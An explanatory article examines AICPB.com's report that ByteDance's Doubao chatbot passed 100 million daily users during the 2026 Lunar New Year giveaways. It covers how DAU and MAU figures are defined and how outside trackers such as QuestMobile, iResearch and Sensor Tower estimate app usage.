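# AICPB.com's tracking data and the claim that Doubao passed 100 million daily users in February 2026

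## The 2026 holiday contest and the ways of counting users

On 25 February 2026 the Reuters reporters Pan and Goh wrote that Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, had passed 100 million daily active users during China's Lunar New Year holiday. Their source was AICPB.com, a private website that tracks Chinese AI products. ByteDance did not immediately answer their request for comment.

Doubao passed 100 million daily active users during an unusual few weeks when four large companies were paying people, in cash or bubble tea, to open a chatbot. It did so on the night it featured in one of the most-watched television programmes in China. The figure's significance depends on those circumstances and on what "daily active user" means, which is not obvious.

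### Four companies and their chatbots

By late 2025, the most widely used AI app in China was Doubao, from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. The Chinese research firm QuestMobile put Doubao at 155 million weekly users in early December, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). Tencent, which runs the messaging and payment app WeChat, has a chatbot called Yuanbao. Its daily use rose tenfold after Tencent added a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and it had nearly 33 million monthly users by September 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). The online shopping company Alibaba renamed its assistant Qwen in November 2025 and soon had more than 30 million monthly users for it. The search company Baidu has Ernie Assistant, called Wenxin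 in Chinese.

In September 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) reported that Doubao had passed 200 million daily active users, twice the 100 million reported in February.

### Why the Lunar New Year

Chinese technology companies have long sought users during the Lunar New Year holiday. Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) explains that hundreds of millions of people travel home and spend time with their families. The 2026 public holiday was longer than most, lasting nine days from 15 February. Relatives who would never install a chatbot themselves are presumably with someone who will do it for them. Companies can also borrow the custom of elders giving young people cash in red envelopes.

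Tencent brought that custom to WeChat in 2014, letting people send each other digital envelopes, or red packets, from a linked bank card. A year later it partnered with the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that the state broadcaster CCTV airs on New Year's Eve to around a billion people. Viewers who shook their phones during the show could win a share of 500 million yuan in cash, according to Beijing Review (2015). WeChat users sent 16 million red packets in 2014, 1 billion in 2015 and 8 billion in 2016, according to *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD. Tencent's payment service gained ground on Alibaba's Alipay, which had dominated the market. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared Tencent's move to Pearl Harbor, and Alibaba outbid Tencent for the next Gala.

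Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said at the company's annual meeting on 26 January 2026 that he hoped Yuanbao's holiday giveaway would bring back the glory of the WeChat red packets, as Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026) reported.

### What the companies gave away

Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies together probably spent more than 8 billion yuan (about 1.2 billion US dollars). Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) summarises the bank's report and breaks down the total.

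| Assistant (owner) | Campaign dates | What the company announced | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie (Baidu) | 26 January to 12 March | 500 million yuan in red packets | 500 million yuan |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1 to 23 February | 1 billion yuan in red packets | 1 billion yuan |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 February to 3 March, after extensions | 3 billion yuan, mostly in vouchers | over 5 billion yuan |
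| Doubao (ByteDance) | 13 to 16 February | Gala partnership, over 100,000 prizes, red packets | over 1.5 billion yuan |

The bank estimated the two larger costs itself. For Alibaba, it multiplied roughly 200 million orders by a 25-yuan voucher, which assumes that every order used a full voucher. For ByteDance, it valued the prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan and added an unstated amount for everything else. The 8 billion figure is therefore reasonable only as a guess at the scale.

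Tencent's campaign was the closest to the old formula. EyeShenzhen (2026) noted that people had to download Yuanbao or update it to the latest version before they could collect anything. They could then move the money to their WeChat wallets. They could earn more draws by completing tasks such as making an image with the chatbot. They could also share links that let friends claim cash, until WeChat, Tencent's own product, blocked those links on 4 February. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Website Crashes*, WeChat did so on the grounds that cash links lure people into constant sharing and end up as harassment, and it blocked the links for Qwen's and Baidu's campaigns too. Tencent brought the giveaway back using passwords.

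Alibaba gave each user a shopping voucher worth 25 yuan, about the price of a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee according to The Information, to spend on orders placed by Qwen. The vouchers covered takeaway food, groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels. More than 300,000 shops accepted them for milk tea, and the rush of orders overwhelmed Qwen's systems, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). A second round from 13 February added cash packets of up to 2,888 yuan. By 23 February people had ordered 102 million drinks through the app, more than half of them milk tea.

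ByteDance started last and concentrated on one evening. Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* reported that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, had announced the Gala partnership on 29 December. ByteDance did not announce its consumer promotion until 10 February, when it offered cash packets of up to 8,888 yuan and a prize draw for robots, drones, 3D printers and the use of cars. Doubao appeared on screen repeatedly during the broadcast on 16 February, and a host invited viewers to join in. ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions, the figure in the headline of Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). This figure counts actions rather than users, and one viewer can account for dozens of them.

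Baidu started first and spent the least. It offered packets of up to 10,000 yuan through its search and Ernie apps, and it tied its campaign to a smaller New Year gala on Beijing's satellite channel.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

A daily active user (DAU) is someone who opens a product at least once on a given day. Weekly active users (WAU) and monthly active users (MAU) are people who open it at least once in a week or a month. Each person counts once per period, however often they open the product. The three figures can differ greatly for the same product.

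Suppose ten people use an app over a four-week month. Two open it every day. Three open it once a week, one on Mondays, one on Wednesdays and one on Saturdays. The other five each open it once that month, and only one of them does so in the second week, on the Friday. The app has three users on the Wednesday of the second week, six over that week and ten over the month, and the company could truthfully report any of these figures.

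Now suppose the owner offers a free cup of tea to anyone who opens the app on the Monday of the third week. All ten users do. DAU is ten that Monday, compared with three on an ordinary Monday, and drops to two on Tuesday. If the five occasional users open the app only on Monday that week, the week's average DAU is about 3.4. MAU is still ten. The owner can truthfully report that daily use more than tripled, even though nobody has formed a new habit of using the app.

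A real giveaway also brings in new users, and the monthly count includes them even if they soon leave. Someone who opened Qwen once on 6 February, claimed the tea and deleted the app still counts as a monthly user for February.

Analysts often divide DAU by MAU to see how much of an audience uses a product routinely. Google's analytics help page *User stickiness* says that higher ratios suggest good engagement and retention. But a promotion can raise the ratio without making the product part of people's routine. In the invented example, the ratio is 30% on the ordinary Wednesday and 100% on the day of the tea.

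Ruwitch (2026), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, met one such user, a delivery driver named Li Hao. He took a free milk tea from Qwen and then went back to Doubao, which he prefers. On the day he claimed the tea, he counted as a daily user of Qwen like any other.

The same pattern appeared on a larger scale when Baidu sponsored the Gala's red packets in 2019. Its DAU rose from 160 million to 300 million over an eight-day campaign that ended on New Year's Eve, according to company data in Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019). Baidu (2019) told investors that the Baidu app had 174 million daily users in March, the month after the Gala. If the two sets of figures cover the same app, about a tenth of the 140 million increase remained. Even that may overstate the campaign's lasting effect, since the app had grown by 28% over the previous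 year and would probably have gained some users anyway.

The two Baidu figures are also different kinds of DAU. The 300 million is a peak. Baidu's annual report for 2020 defined DAU as an average across the days of a period, so the 174 million is a monthly average if Baidu used the same definition in 2019. Doubao's 100 million is a figure for one day, 16 February, so it is more comparable to the 300 million.

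Giveaways sometimes create a lasting habit, as WeChat's did. Requiring a bank card cannot be the whole explanation, because Baidu also required one before paying out in 2019, as Caixin's *China’s Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019) reported. A likelier reason is that WeChat's gift was also its product, so anyone who received a red packet only had to send one on to use the service as Tencent intended. By that reasoning, Alibaba's vouchers had a better chance of lasting effect in 2026 than Tencent's cash, since spending a voucher meant using Qwen the way Alibaba wanted. A Gala prize draw seems less likely to have a lasting effect, although many viewers may have found Doubao useful once they had opened it.

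The "users" in these counts are often devices. Baidu's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines MAU as the number of mobile devices that launched its apps in a month. Under that definition, a person who opens an app on both a phone and a tablet counts twice, and a couple who share a phone count once.

### Who is doing the counting

Published usage numbers for Chinese chatbots are of three kinds. A company figure comes from the owner's records. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026), for example, reported that Tencent had announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users. The owner has the best data but chooses which of it to publish. An insider figure comes from unnamed people with knowledge of those records, and readers cannot check it. A third-party estimate comes from an outside organisation, such as QuestMobile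 or AICPB, that observes part of the activity and estimates the rest.

User figures from different sources can conflict. In December 2025, KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reported an insider figure that, if correct, means Doubao reached the milestone about two months before the holiday credited with it.

Press reports can also confuse company figures with outside estimates. Pan and Goh cited AICPB's data for the finding that people placed nearly 200 million orders through Qwen over the holiday, while Nikkei Asia attributed the same number to Qwen itself. AICPB had probably repeated Alibaba's announcement, in which case Reuters presented a company figure as an outside estimate.

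Two sources can also both be right while counting different things. Baidu (2026) reported, from its internal records, that Ernie Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025. In the QuestMobile data that Morgan Stanley used, the Ernie app never exceeded 3.4 million weekly users during the holiday campaign. Sampling error or the difference between weekly and monthly counts can hardly explain a gap that wide. Baidu is probably counting everyone who uses the assistant inside its main search app, which had 679 million monthly users that December, while QuestMobile's figure covers only people who open the separate Ernie app.

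## How outside trackers estimate the use of an app

ByteDance can count Doubao's users because the app contacts ByteDance's servers whenever someone opens it. An outside tracker doesn't have those records, so it has to estimate the number of users from other data. It can monitor a sample of phones, collect reports from code inside other companies' apps, infer downloads from app-store rankings, or estimate visits to a website. Most trackers combine these methods.

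### Watching a sample of phones

Sensor Tower, an American firm whose figures the press often cites, recruits a panel through apps that it owns. The company's *Responsibly Sourced Data* describes a panel of millions of people worldwide who provide data about their phone use in exchange for the apps. *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, examined each of those apps. ActionDash and StayFree measure screen time, so they record which apps a person opens and for how long. Adblock Luna blocks ads by routing all of a phone's internet traffic through a private network, whose operator can see which services the phone contacts. Sensor Tower claimed that Adblock Luna had more than 15 million users.

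The tracker observes its panellists' phones directly and infers everyone else's behaviour from them, so it misses whatever sets panellists apart from other people. Daring Fireball doubted that people who install an app to break their phone addiction use phones like the rest of the public. It also said that pollsters can eventually check their estimates against an election result, while nobody outside the companies learns how many people opened an app. That is slightly overstated, because some app owners do share their records with trackers. But a correction that works for those apps may not work for Doubao, which is far larger than almost all of them.

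Two Chinese firms supply many of the published figures for chatbots but explain little about their methods. iResearch uses UserTracker, a database that monitors activity on computers and mobile devices. In the small print of *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), iResearch warns that it produces some figures with a statistical model and that the sample affects its survey results. QuestMobile credits its research to "massive proprietary data resources" and data mining, which doesn't tell readers whether its sample is large or typical.

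### Collecting reports from code inside other apps

To send notifications, many Chinese developers add a ready-made package of code, called a software development kit (SDK), from Aurora Mobile. Aurora owns MoonFox, which sells estimates of app use. *At a Glance*, a description of the product as of July 2020 by the financial data company FactSet, says that Aurora can collect some information about a phone when an app containing its code is active. Aurora cannot see who the user is or what they do within each app.

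This gives Aurora a much larger sample than a panel of volunteers could. FactSet put Aurora's reach at more than 1.3 billion devices a month, when iResearch (2024) counted 1.37 billion mobile devices in use in China. If the two counts are comparable, Aurora had some contact with about 95% of the devices in China. Aurora Mobile's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American regulators for 2025, states that developers had put its code into about 2 million apps. Aurora uses this code to collect data on installations, removals and app use.

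The same filing reports 2.0 billion "monthly active SDKs" in December 2025. A phone with five apps that contain Aurora's code can count five times in this figure, so it isn't the number of phones in the sample.

Even on the phones it reaches, how much Aurora sees depends on what the operating system lets one app learn about another. Daring Fireball thought that a Sensor Tower game could reveal nothing about whether its player used Threads, Meta's social network. Aurora evidently learns more than that from at least some phones, but it presumably has to fill gaps with a model. Aurora argues in the filing that its data are less biased because the phones belong to people who chose a news app or a game rather than to recruited panellists. The argument is reasonable, although phones with few apps, such as those of some older people, are probably still harder to observe.

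### Turning store rankings into downloads

App stores publish rankings but not the number of downloads behind them. Trackers estimate those numbers with help from developers who share their real figures. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* describes models built on shared figures from more than 225,000 apps and on rankings that the firm collects every hour from Apple's and Google's stores.

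A tracker can estimate an app's downloads by comparing its store rank with the ranks of apps whose developers share their figures. If the app ranked 10th on some day had 50,000 downloads and the app ranked 20th had 30,000, the app ranked 15th probably had around 40,000. With figures from thousands of apps, the tracker can draw a curve from rank to downloads and use it to estimate downloads for every other app. Appfigures, a rival firm, notes that this kind of modeling requires assumptions.

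The curve gives downloads, and many people who download an app don't keep using it. Zhang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, cited Sensor Tower data showing almost 9 million downloads of Doubao on Apple devices in the year to April 2024, but only a little over 4 million monthly users. The method also requires app store rankings. Sensor Tower covers Apple's App Store and Google Play, but Google Play does not operate in mainland China, where people with Android phones mostly get apps from stores run by phone makers and internet companies.

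### Estimating visits to a website

Many people use chatbots in a web browser. Similarweb, which specialises in web traffic, combines four sources: analytics that website and app owners choose to share, activity on devices with Similarweb's products installed, data bought or obtained from partners such as internet providers, and public information. Semrush, a competitor, uses a similar mixture and processes about 25 billion web addresses a day, according to *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* by the World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang (2025).

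Researchers used Semrush's data to compare chatbots around the world and considered it reliable, having checked it in earlier work against search trends and app downloads. They also listed its weaknesses, several of which matter for Doubao. Semrush's coverage is best for visits that start from Google and limited for those that start from Baidu, so its estimates are less accurate for China, where more than 90% of Doubao's web use takes place. Semrush also misses people who reach a model through another company's product. Its estimates of past traffic can change when it updates its algorithms, so the figure for a given month may depend on when someone looks it up.

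Counting visits is also different from counting users. DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that became famous in January 2025, had 6.2 million visits to its website on 24 January and 1.64 million daily users of its Android app, according to Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT*. The website did not necessarily have almost four times as many users as the app, because one person can make several visits in a day and the app figure leaves out iPhones.

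### From a panel to a national figure

A tracker estimates an app's national use from a sample of phones, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a country has 1 billion phones and a tracker observes a panel of 100,000, so each observed phone represents 10,000 phones. If 9,000 phones in the panel open a certain chatbot one day, that is 9% of the panel. The tracker applies that share to all 1 billion phones and reports 90 million daily active users (DAU).

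If the tracker chose the phones at random, chance alone would rarely put the result more than about 2 million away from the truth. That is a small error. The larger danger is that the panel differs from the country. Suppose young people with Android phones use the chatbot more than others do, and that the tracker's recruitment happens to attract them:

| Group | Phones in the country | Share that open the chatbot | Openers in a representative panel | Openers in the skewed panel |
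|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Android users | 200 million | 21% | 4,200 of 20,000 | 10,500 of 50,000 |
| Everyone else | 800 million | 6% | 4,800 of 80,000 | 3,000 of 50,000 |
| Total | 1 billion | 9% | 9,000 of 100,000 | 13,500 of 100,000 |

With the skewed panel, the tracker scales 13.5% up to 135 million, 50% more than the true figure. Recruiting more people in the same way would not help, because a panel of 10 million phones with the same skew would also give 135 million, with an even smaller margin of error.

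Trackers usually remove this bias by weighting the panel. Suppose census or sales data show that young Android users own 200 million phones. The tracker's 50,000 panellists from that group should then represent 4,000 phones each, and the other 50,000 should represent 16,000 each. The 10,500 young panellists who opened the app represent 42 million phones, and the 3,000 others who opened it represent 48 million, for a total of 90 million.

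But a tracker can only weight by characteristics it knows about. Suppose the panellists in the "everyone else" group joined through a screen-time app and are keener on new technology than the people they represent, so that 8% of them open the chatbot rather than 6%. The 4,000 who open it then stand for 64 million phones, and the weighted total is 106 million. The tracker's data on age and phone type would not reveal the mistake.

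Trackers also need to update the weights as the number of phones changes. WiseApp, a South Korean tracker, lists the dates of its updates in its *Statistical Criteria Change History*, most recently the end of August 2026 for daily data. Customers can use these dates to tell whether an app grew that week or the tracker started multiplying by a larger number.

### Why one day is harder than a month

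The figure of 100 million daily users for Doubao is an estimate for Lunar New Year's Eve. That day was quite unlike the ones before it, so the number of users is harder to estimate than an ordinary month's average.

A promotion can attract people whom the panel represents poorly. In the invented country, suppose a television show raises the share of young Android users who open the chatbot from 21% to 24%, and the share of everyone else from 6% to 12%. True DAU rises from 90 million to 144 million, or by 60%. The estimate from the unweighted, skewed panel rises from 135 million to 180 million, or by 33%. The estimate is too high on both days, but it understates the increase. A giveaway that mostly attracted young Android users would make the panel overstate the increase instead.

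Weighting helps, but it magnifies chance variation in groups with few panellists. If only 500 panellists are over 65 and they stand for 100 million phones, each one counts for 200,000. Suppose 50 of them open the chatbot on the night of the show. Chance could easily have made it 40 or 60, which would move the national figure by 2 million in either direction. Averaging the daily figures over a month cancels out some of these random errors.

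Trackers also fit their models to data from ordinary days. The habits of someone who opens a chatbot every morning are easy to extrapolate, but people who arrive in a sudden rush of newcomers may open it only once. In February 2025, the first full month of DeepSeek's popularity, 李 found that 44% of its user devices belonged to newcomers who had barely tried it or any other AI app. A model fitted to December's regular users would have estimated these newcomers' use poorly. A new product also has little past data to fit a model to. Similarweb had only a few days of data on DeepSeek's app when it published its January estimates.

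Store rankings are even less informative when downloads surge. An app ranks first whether it has twice as many downloads as the second app or twenty times as many. The tracker's curve from rank to downloads has no known points beyond first place, so the tracker has to guess how much higher the downloads go.

A sudden surge can make an app's use hard to estimate, as happened when Threads launched. Meta announced 100 million sign-ups in five days. Anthony Bartolacci, a managing director at Sensor Tower, told CNBC that the launch "really did 'break the internet,' or at least the Sensor Tower models" (quoted in Daring Fireball). In *Threads Came and Went but Remini Stayed*, Ariel (2023) reported Appfigures' estimate of 163 million downloads in July but said it was probably too low, because estimating such a steep rise accurately is "nearly impossible".

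Estimates of daily use disagreed as well. Similarweb estimated that Threads had 49 million daily users on Android phones alone on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Threads users are already spending less time in the app*. Morris (2023), in *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%*, reported that Sensor Tower put the peak at 44 million. If Sensor Tower was also counting iPhones, its estimate for all phones was lower than Similarweb's for Android alone. Both firms correctly showed that use was falling fast. Similarweb's figure more than halved within a week, and Sensor Tower's was down 82% by the end of the month. Trackers are generally better at showing the direction of a change than the size of a peak, and Sensor Tower recommends its estimates for "directional analysis".

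### What each total includes

Trackers' totals also differ because they cover different things.

One difference between trackers is whether they count devices or people. iResearch counts devices, and found 1.39 billion mobile devices in use in China in the second half of 2023. QuestMobile counted about 1.2 billion monthly users of the mobile internet that December, according to Statista's *Number of monthly active mobile internet users in China*. iResearch's total is about 16% higher, roughly as one might expect if a fair number of people have a second phone or a tablet.

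The same explanation seems to work for some chatbots. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), a monthly report on AI use, counted 438 million devices with Doubao activity in April 2026. For the first half of the year, QuestMobile gave Doubao 382 million monthly users, according to 凤凰网's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026), a story on the Phoenix news portal. The two firms' figures for the three largest assistants compare as follows:

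| App | iResearch, devices, April 2026 | QuestMobile, users, first half of 2026 | iResearch relative to QuestMobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 438 million | 382 million | 15% higher |
| Qwen | 192 million | 167 million | 15% higher |
| DeepSeek | 102 million | 130 million | 22% lower |

Doubao and Qwen fit the pattern very closely. DeepSeek does not, because its device count is lower than its count of device owners, when it should be at least as high. The periods differ slightly, but iResearch's figures for DeepSeek had barely changed in the preceding three months, so timing is unlikely to explain the gap. The two firms' samples or models must differ in a way that particularly affects DeepSeek. Estimates for that app could therefore be off by perhaps a third, even in a fairly steady month.

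Timing matters much more during a surge. In early 2025, 李 counted 18.9 million devices using DeepSeek in January, 88.3 million in February and 105.5 million in March. Doubao's count rose from 48.2 million to 59.1 million and then 74.1 million over the same months. Comparing iResearch's January figure for DeepSeek with another firm's February figure could show a nearly fivefold difference even if both were exactly right. DeepSeek was also behind Doubao in January but ahead of it in February.

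The choice of measure can also change which app ranks higher. In March, DeepSeek had more devices than Doubao, but people opened Doubao 3.29 billion times and DeepSeek 2.28 billion times, or about 44 times per device for Doubao and 22 for DeepSeek. An app that people open more often can easily have more daily users, even if it has fewer monthly users.

Trackers also differ in which stores and platforms they cover. In May 2024, Sensor Tower estimated that Doubao had just over 4 million monthly users on Apple devices in China. A week earlier, ByteDance had announced that the app had 26 million across mobile devices and PCs. Zhang reported both figures and noted that Sensor Tower's research left out Android stores. The figures are compatible if Apple devices accounted for about 15% of Doubao's users, which is plausible in a country where most phones run Android. But they don't confirm each other,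 because nobody outside ByteDance knew the real share.

Estimating an app's total users by assuming a typical split between Apple and Android doesn't work well, because the split varies too much from app to app. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), Moore and Zhao, of the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that almost 90% of the monthly mobile users of Google's Gemini were on Android, compared with 60% for ChatGPT. A count of iPhone users would have to be multiplied by about ten for Gemini and by two and a half for ChatGPT.

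People also use Doubao through its website. Moore and Zhao ranked Doubao fourth in the world among AI apps on phones but only 12th among AI websites. A tracker may count someone who uses both the app and the website on the same day as one user or two, depending on whether it can identify them as the same person.

iResearch tried to cover more of this activity in its April 2026 report. It published an index of average daily users that takes in apps, websites and personal use of APIs, the connections through which someone's own software can send requests to a model. ByteDance came first with 477, followed by Alibaba with 240, Tencent with 229 and DeepSeek with 213. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese AI company, came last of the eight with 103.

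iResearch defines each of these numbers as a company's daily users divided by the average for all eight companies, times 100, so they are not millions of users. The eight values should then average 100, but they average 200, most likely because iResearch added 100 to every score. If so, the index makes the differences between companies look much smaller than they are. ByteDance would have about 2.7 times as many daily users as Alibaba, rather than twice as many, and more than 100 times as many as MiniMax, rather than less than five times as many. iResearch's app data support this explanation, with Doubao on about 160 times as many devices as MiniMax in the same month.

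The report also gives a separate index for websites, in which Qwen falls from second place to fifth and DeepSeek moves up to second. According to iResearch, this is because programmers and researchers tend to use DeepSeek on a computer, while Qwen's shopping and delivery services suit a phone. A tracker that covers only apps therefore overstates Qwen's use relative to DeepSeek's.

AI functions inside other products are the hardest to count. Tencent has built Yuanbao into more than ten of its product lines, including WeChat and its QQ browser, according to iResearch, and Alibaba has connected Qwen to its shopping and payment apps. Counts of the separate Yuanbao and Qwen apps leave out this use, as they do for Baidu's Ernie. QuestMobile's list of AI-native apps also leaves out the assistants that phone makers install on their own phones. ByteDance is known in this market mostly for a separate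 app, Doubao, so rankings of separate apps probably show it further ahead of its rivals than a count of everyone who uses each company's AI would.

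## AICPB.com and the figures it published in February 2026

AICPB.com is a website that ranks AI products by how much people use them. Its Chinese name is AI产品榜 ("AI product rankings"), and CPB stands for 产品榜 (*chanpin bang*). It covers both Chinese products and foreign ones such as ChatGPT.

### Who runs the site

Feng named Li Bangzhu as the site's founder in *Alibaba-backed Moonshot AI narrows gap with Baidu's Ernie Bot*, a South China Morning Post article. Bangzhu may be a pen name, since it would mean something like "master of the rankings" if written with 榜, the character for "rankings" in the site's name.

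Li also comments in the press on the companies that AICPB ranks. In spring 2024, Li told Feng that people knew Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, for particular uses such as analysing long texts. Li did not expect Kimi to overtake Baidu's Ernie Bot soon, because Ernie Bot already had so many users. In 2025, Li told Chow, in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*, that ByteDance was "very serious" about improving Doubao and kept asking which practical problems it should solve. Chow's user figures came from QuestMobile, so the newspaper was consulting Li as an industry analyst, not a data source.

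Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, competes with ByteDance and has invested in Moonshot. This ownership might be a reason to distrust the newspaper's choice of figures, but the AICPB data it published in 2024 put Alibaba's own chatbot behind its rivals.

### From visits to users

AICPB has not always counted users. Its figures for March 2024, as Feng reported them, were for total traffic to each chatbot's website and app:

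| Chatbot (owner) | Visits in March 2024 | Change from February |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | nearly 15 million | up 48% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 12.6 million | more than quadrupled |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba) | 5.2 million | up 44% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.86 billion | up 9% |

These are visits rather than users, so Kimi's 12.6 million could have come from 12.6 million people visiting once or 630,000 people visiting 20 times each. Kimi's developer had just announced that it could process 2 million Chinese characters in a conversation, up from 200,000, and the resulting traffic caused an outage of at least two days. People who tried again after finding the service down may have added visits without adding users.

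However, the number of users in a month cannot exceed the number of visits, which gives a rough check on AICPB's ranking. ByteDance's May 2024 figure of 26 million monthly users for Doubao, which Zhang reported, implies at least 26 million visits a month, far more than AICPB had counted for Ernie Bot in March. Yet AICPB ranked Kimi second among Chinese chatbots, which left Doubao with fewer than 12.6 million visits, if AICPB included it at all. Doubao's use could have more than doubled in about two months, but it seems more likely that AICPB was missing much of it. Doubao is mainly a phone app, and AICPB's traffic count may have captured websites much better than apps, even though it was supposed to cover both.

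Later in 2024, AICPB was publishing counts of monthly users. Jiang, in *China's hottest AI bot?*, reported that it counted 51 million for Doubao, 12.5 million for Ernie Bot (which Baidu had renamed Wenxiaoyan) and 10 million for Kimi. Doubao had moved from outside the top two to first place, with about four times as many users as Ernie Bot. It had certainly grown, but some of the apparent rise probably came from the change of measure.

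By early 2025 AICPB was also publishing daily user counts. According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January*, those counts covered only mobile apps. If AICPB used the same method in February 2026, its figure for Doubao excludes anyone who used only the website. The omission probably matters little for New Year's Eve, when most people watching television with their families would have used a phone.

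VnExpress' *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT in new monthly visits* reported AICPB's count of 33.7 million monthly users for DeepSeek alongside about 800 million monthly visits. The two figures cannot be used to calculate visits per user, because AICPB's count excluded web users and covered January, when the app had been available for only three weeks.

### AICPB's earlier estimates compared with others

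Other trackers published figures for some of the same apps at about the same time. Peng reported QuestMobile's estimates for November 2024 in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, and 李 reported iResearch's device counts for January 2025.

| App | AICPB, monthly users | Other tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, 2024 | 51 million | 56 million (QuestMobile, November) |
| Kimi, 2024 | 10 million | about 22 million (QuestMobile, November) |
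| Doubao, January 2025 | 78.6 million | 48.2 million devices (iResearch) |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | 33.7 million worldwide | 18.9 million devices (iResearch) |

The two estimates for Doubao in 2024 are close. QuestMobile found that Doubao's monthly users had doubled between June and November, so a difference of a few weeks could account for the whole gap. The estimates for Kimi differ by more than a factor of two. Kimi was growing too, but if both Doubao figures are about right, the two sets of estimates cannot be from months very far apart, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

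Such a gap matters when judging Li's forecast about Kimi and Ernie Bot. By AICPB's count, Li was right, since Ernie Bot was still ahead later that year. But QuestMobile ranked Kimi second only to Doubao in November, which would mean Kimi had overtaken Ernie Bot within eight months of the forecast.

The January 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. AICPB's estimate for Doubao is 63% higher than iResearch's, although iResearch counts devices, which should if anything produce a larger number. AICPB's figure for DeepSeek is worldwide, and KrASIA put China's share at 30.7%. If that share applies to monthly users, AICPB's figure implies about 10.3 million in China, compared with iResearch's 18.9 million devices. Doubao would then have had over seven times as many users in China as DeepSeek by AICPB's count, compared with about two and a half times as many by iResearch's.

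QuestMobile's and iResearch's figures could also be wrong, so these comparisons don't prove that AICPB's were. In the same month, AICPB's figure was higher than iResearch's for one app and lower for another, so raising or lowering all of AICPB's figures by a fixed percentage would not remove the differences.

News sites can change the meaning of AICPB's numbers when they repeat them. KrASIA reported that DeepSeek "averaged" 22.2 million daily users in January 2025, but the app came out on 11 January and was available for only 21 days that month. To average 22.2 million over all 31 days, it would have needed nearly 33 million users on each of those 21 days, almost all of its 33.7 million monthly users.

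An average over the 21 days alone is hardly more believable, because DeepSeek became famous only towards the end of the month. TrendForce's *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (2025) gives 22.15 million, which must be the same figure, as the level DeepSeek had reached 21 days after its launch. KrASIA also gave an "average" of 21.6 million for the first 20 days. The two numbers look like readings for the 20th and 21st days that someone mistook for averages.

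### What AICPB's method leaves open

Apart from KrASIA's remark about web users, neither these news reports nor Pan and Goh's Reuters report on Doubao explains how AICPB arrives at its numbers, who pays for the site or whether it does business with the companies it ranks.

AICPB could have its own panel of phones, but a ranking site doesn't need one. RankmyAI, a similar site, discloses in its *Methodology* that it ranks AI tools using Similarweb's estimates of website visits, and that these estimates count repeat visits and do not cover traffic in apps.

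Without the missing information about AICPB, readers can't tell whether a match between its February figures and another source is independent support. If AICPB buys data from a larger tracker, a match with that tracker would not be independent. Nor would a match with a company's announcement if AICPB adjusts its estimates to fit such announcements. This could matter for Yuanbao, whose peak of 50 million in AICPB's data matches the level Tencent announced, while QuestMobile's estimate was 40.5 million, according to Wallstreetcn.

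Readers also cannot tell how large the margin of error is, or whether AICPB adjusted for atypical users who open a chatbot during a television show. They cannot tell whether it counts Android phones directly or extrapolates from iPhones. A commercial tie to ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba would be another reason for caution, though there is no evidence of one.

### The February figures

AICPB published its holiday data on Wednesday 25 February 2026, and Pan and Goh reported them the same day, attributing the figures to "a private survey". Reuters uses this phrase for data that do not come from a government. It calls some monthly surveys of Chinese factories private to distinguish them from the official one. The AICPB data were public despite the word "private", and they almost certainly came from some kind of device or traffic data rather than a questionnaire, since they included daily readings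 for several apps over three weeks.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. They had at most a few hours to reply, on the second day after a nine-day public holiday, so their silence is not evidence for or against the figures.

These are the daily figures that Reuters took from AICPB, with the growth worked out from them where Reuters did not give it:

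| App | Early February | 16 February | Level on 16 February relative to early February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 25 million (implied) | over 100 million | about 4 times |
| Yuanbao | 20 million | 50 million | 2.5 times |
| Qwen | under 10 million | 30 million | over 3 times |

All three apps lost users after 16 February. AICPB judged Qwen's fall the smallest. Qwen still had 22 million users on 21 February, which was 73% of its peak and more than twice its level at the start of the month. Reuters gave no 21 February figures for the other two apps.

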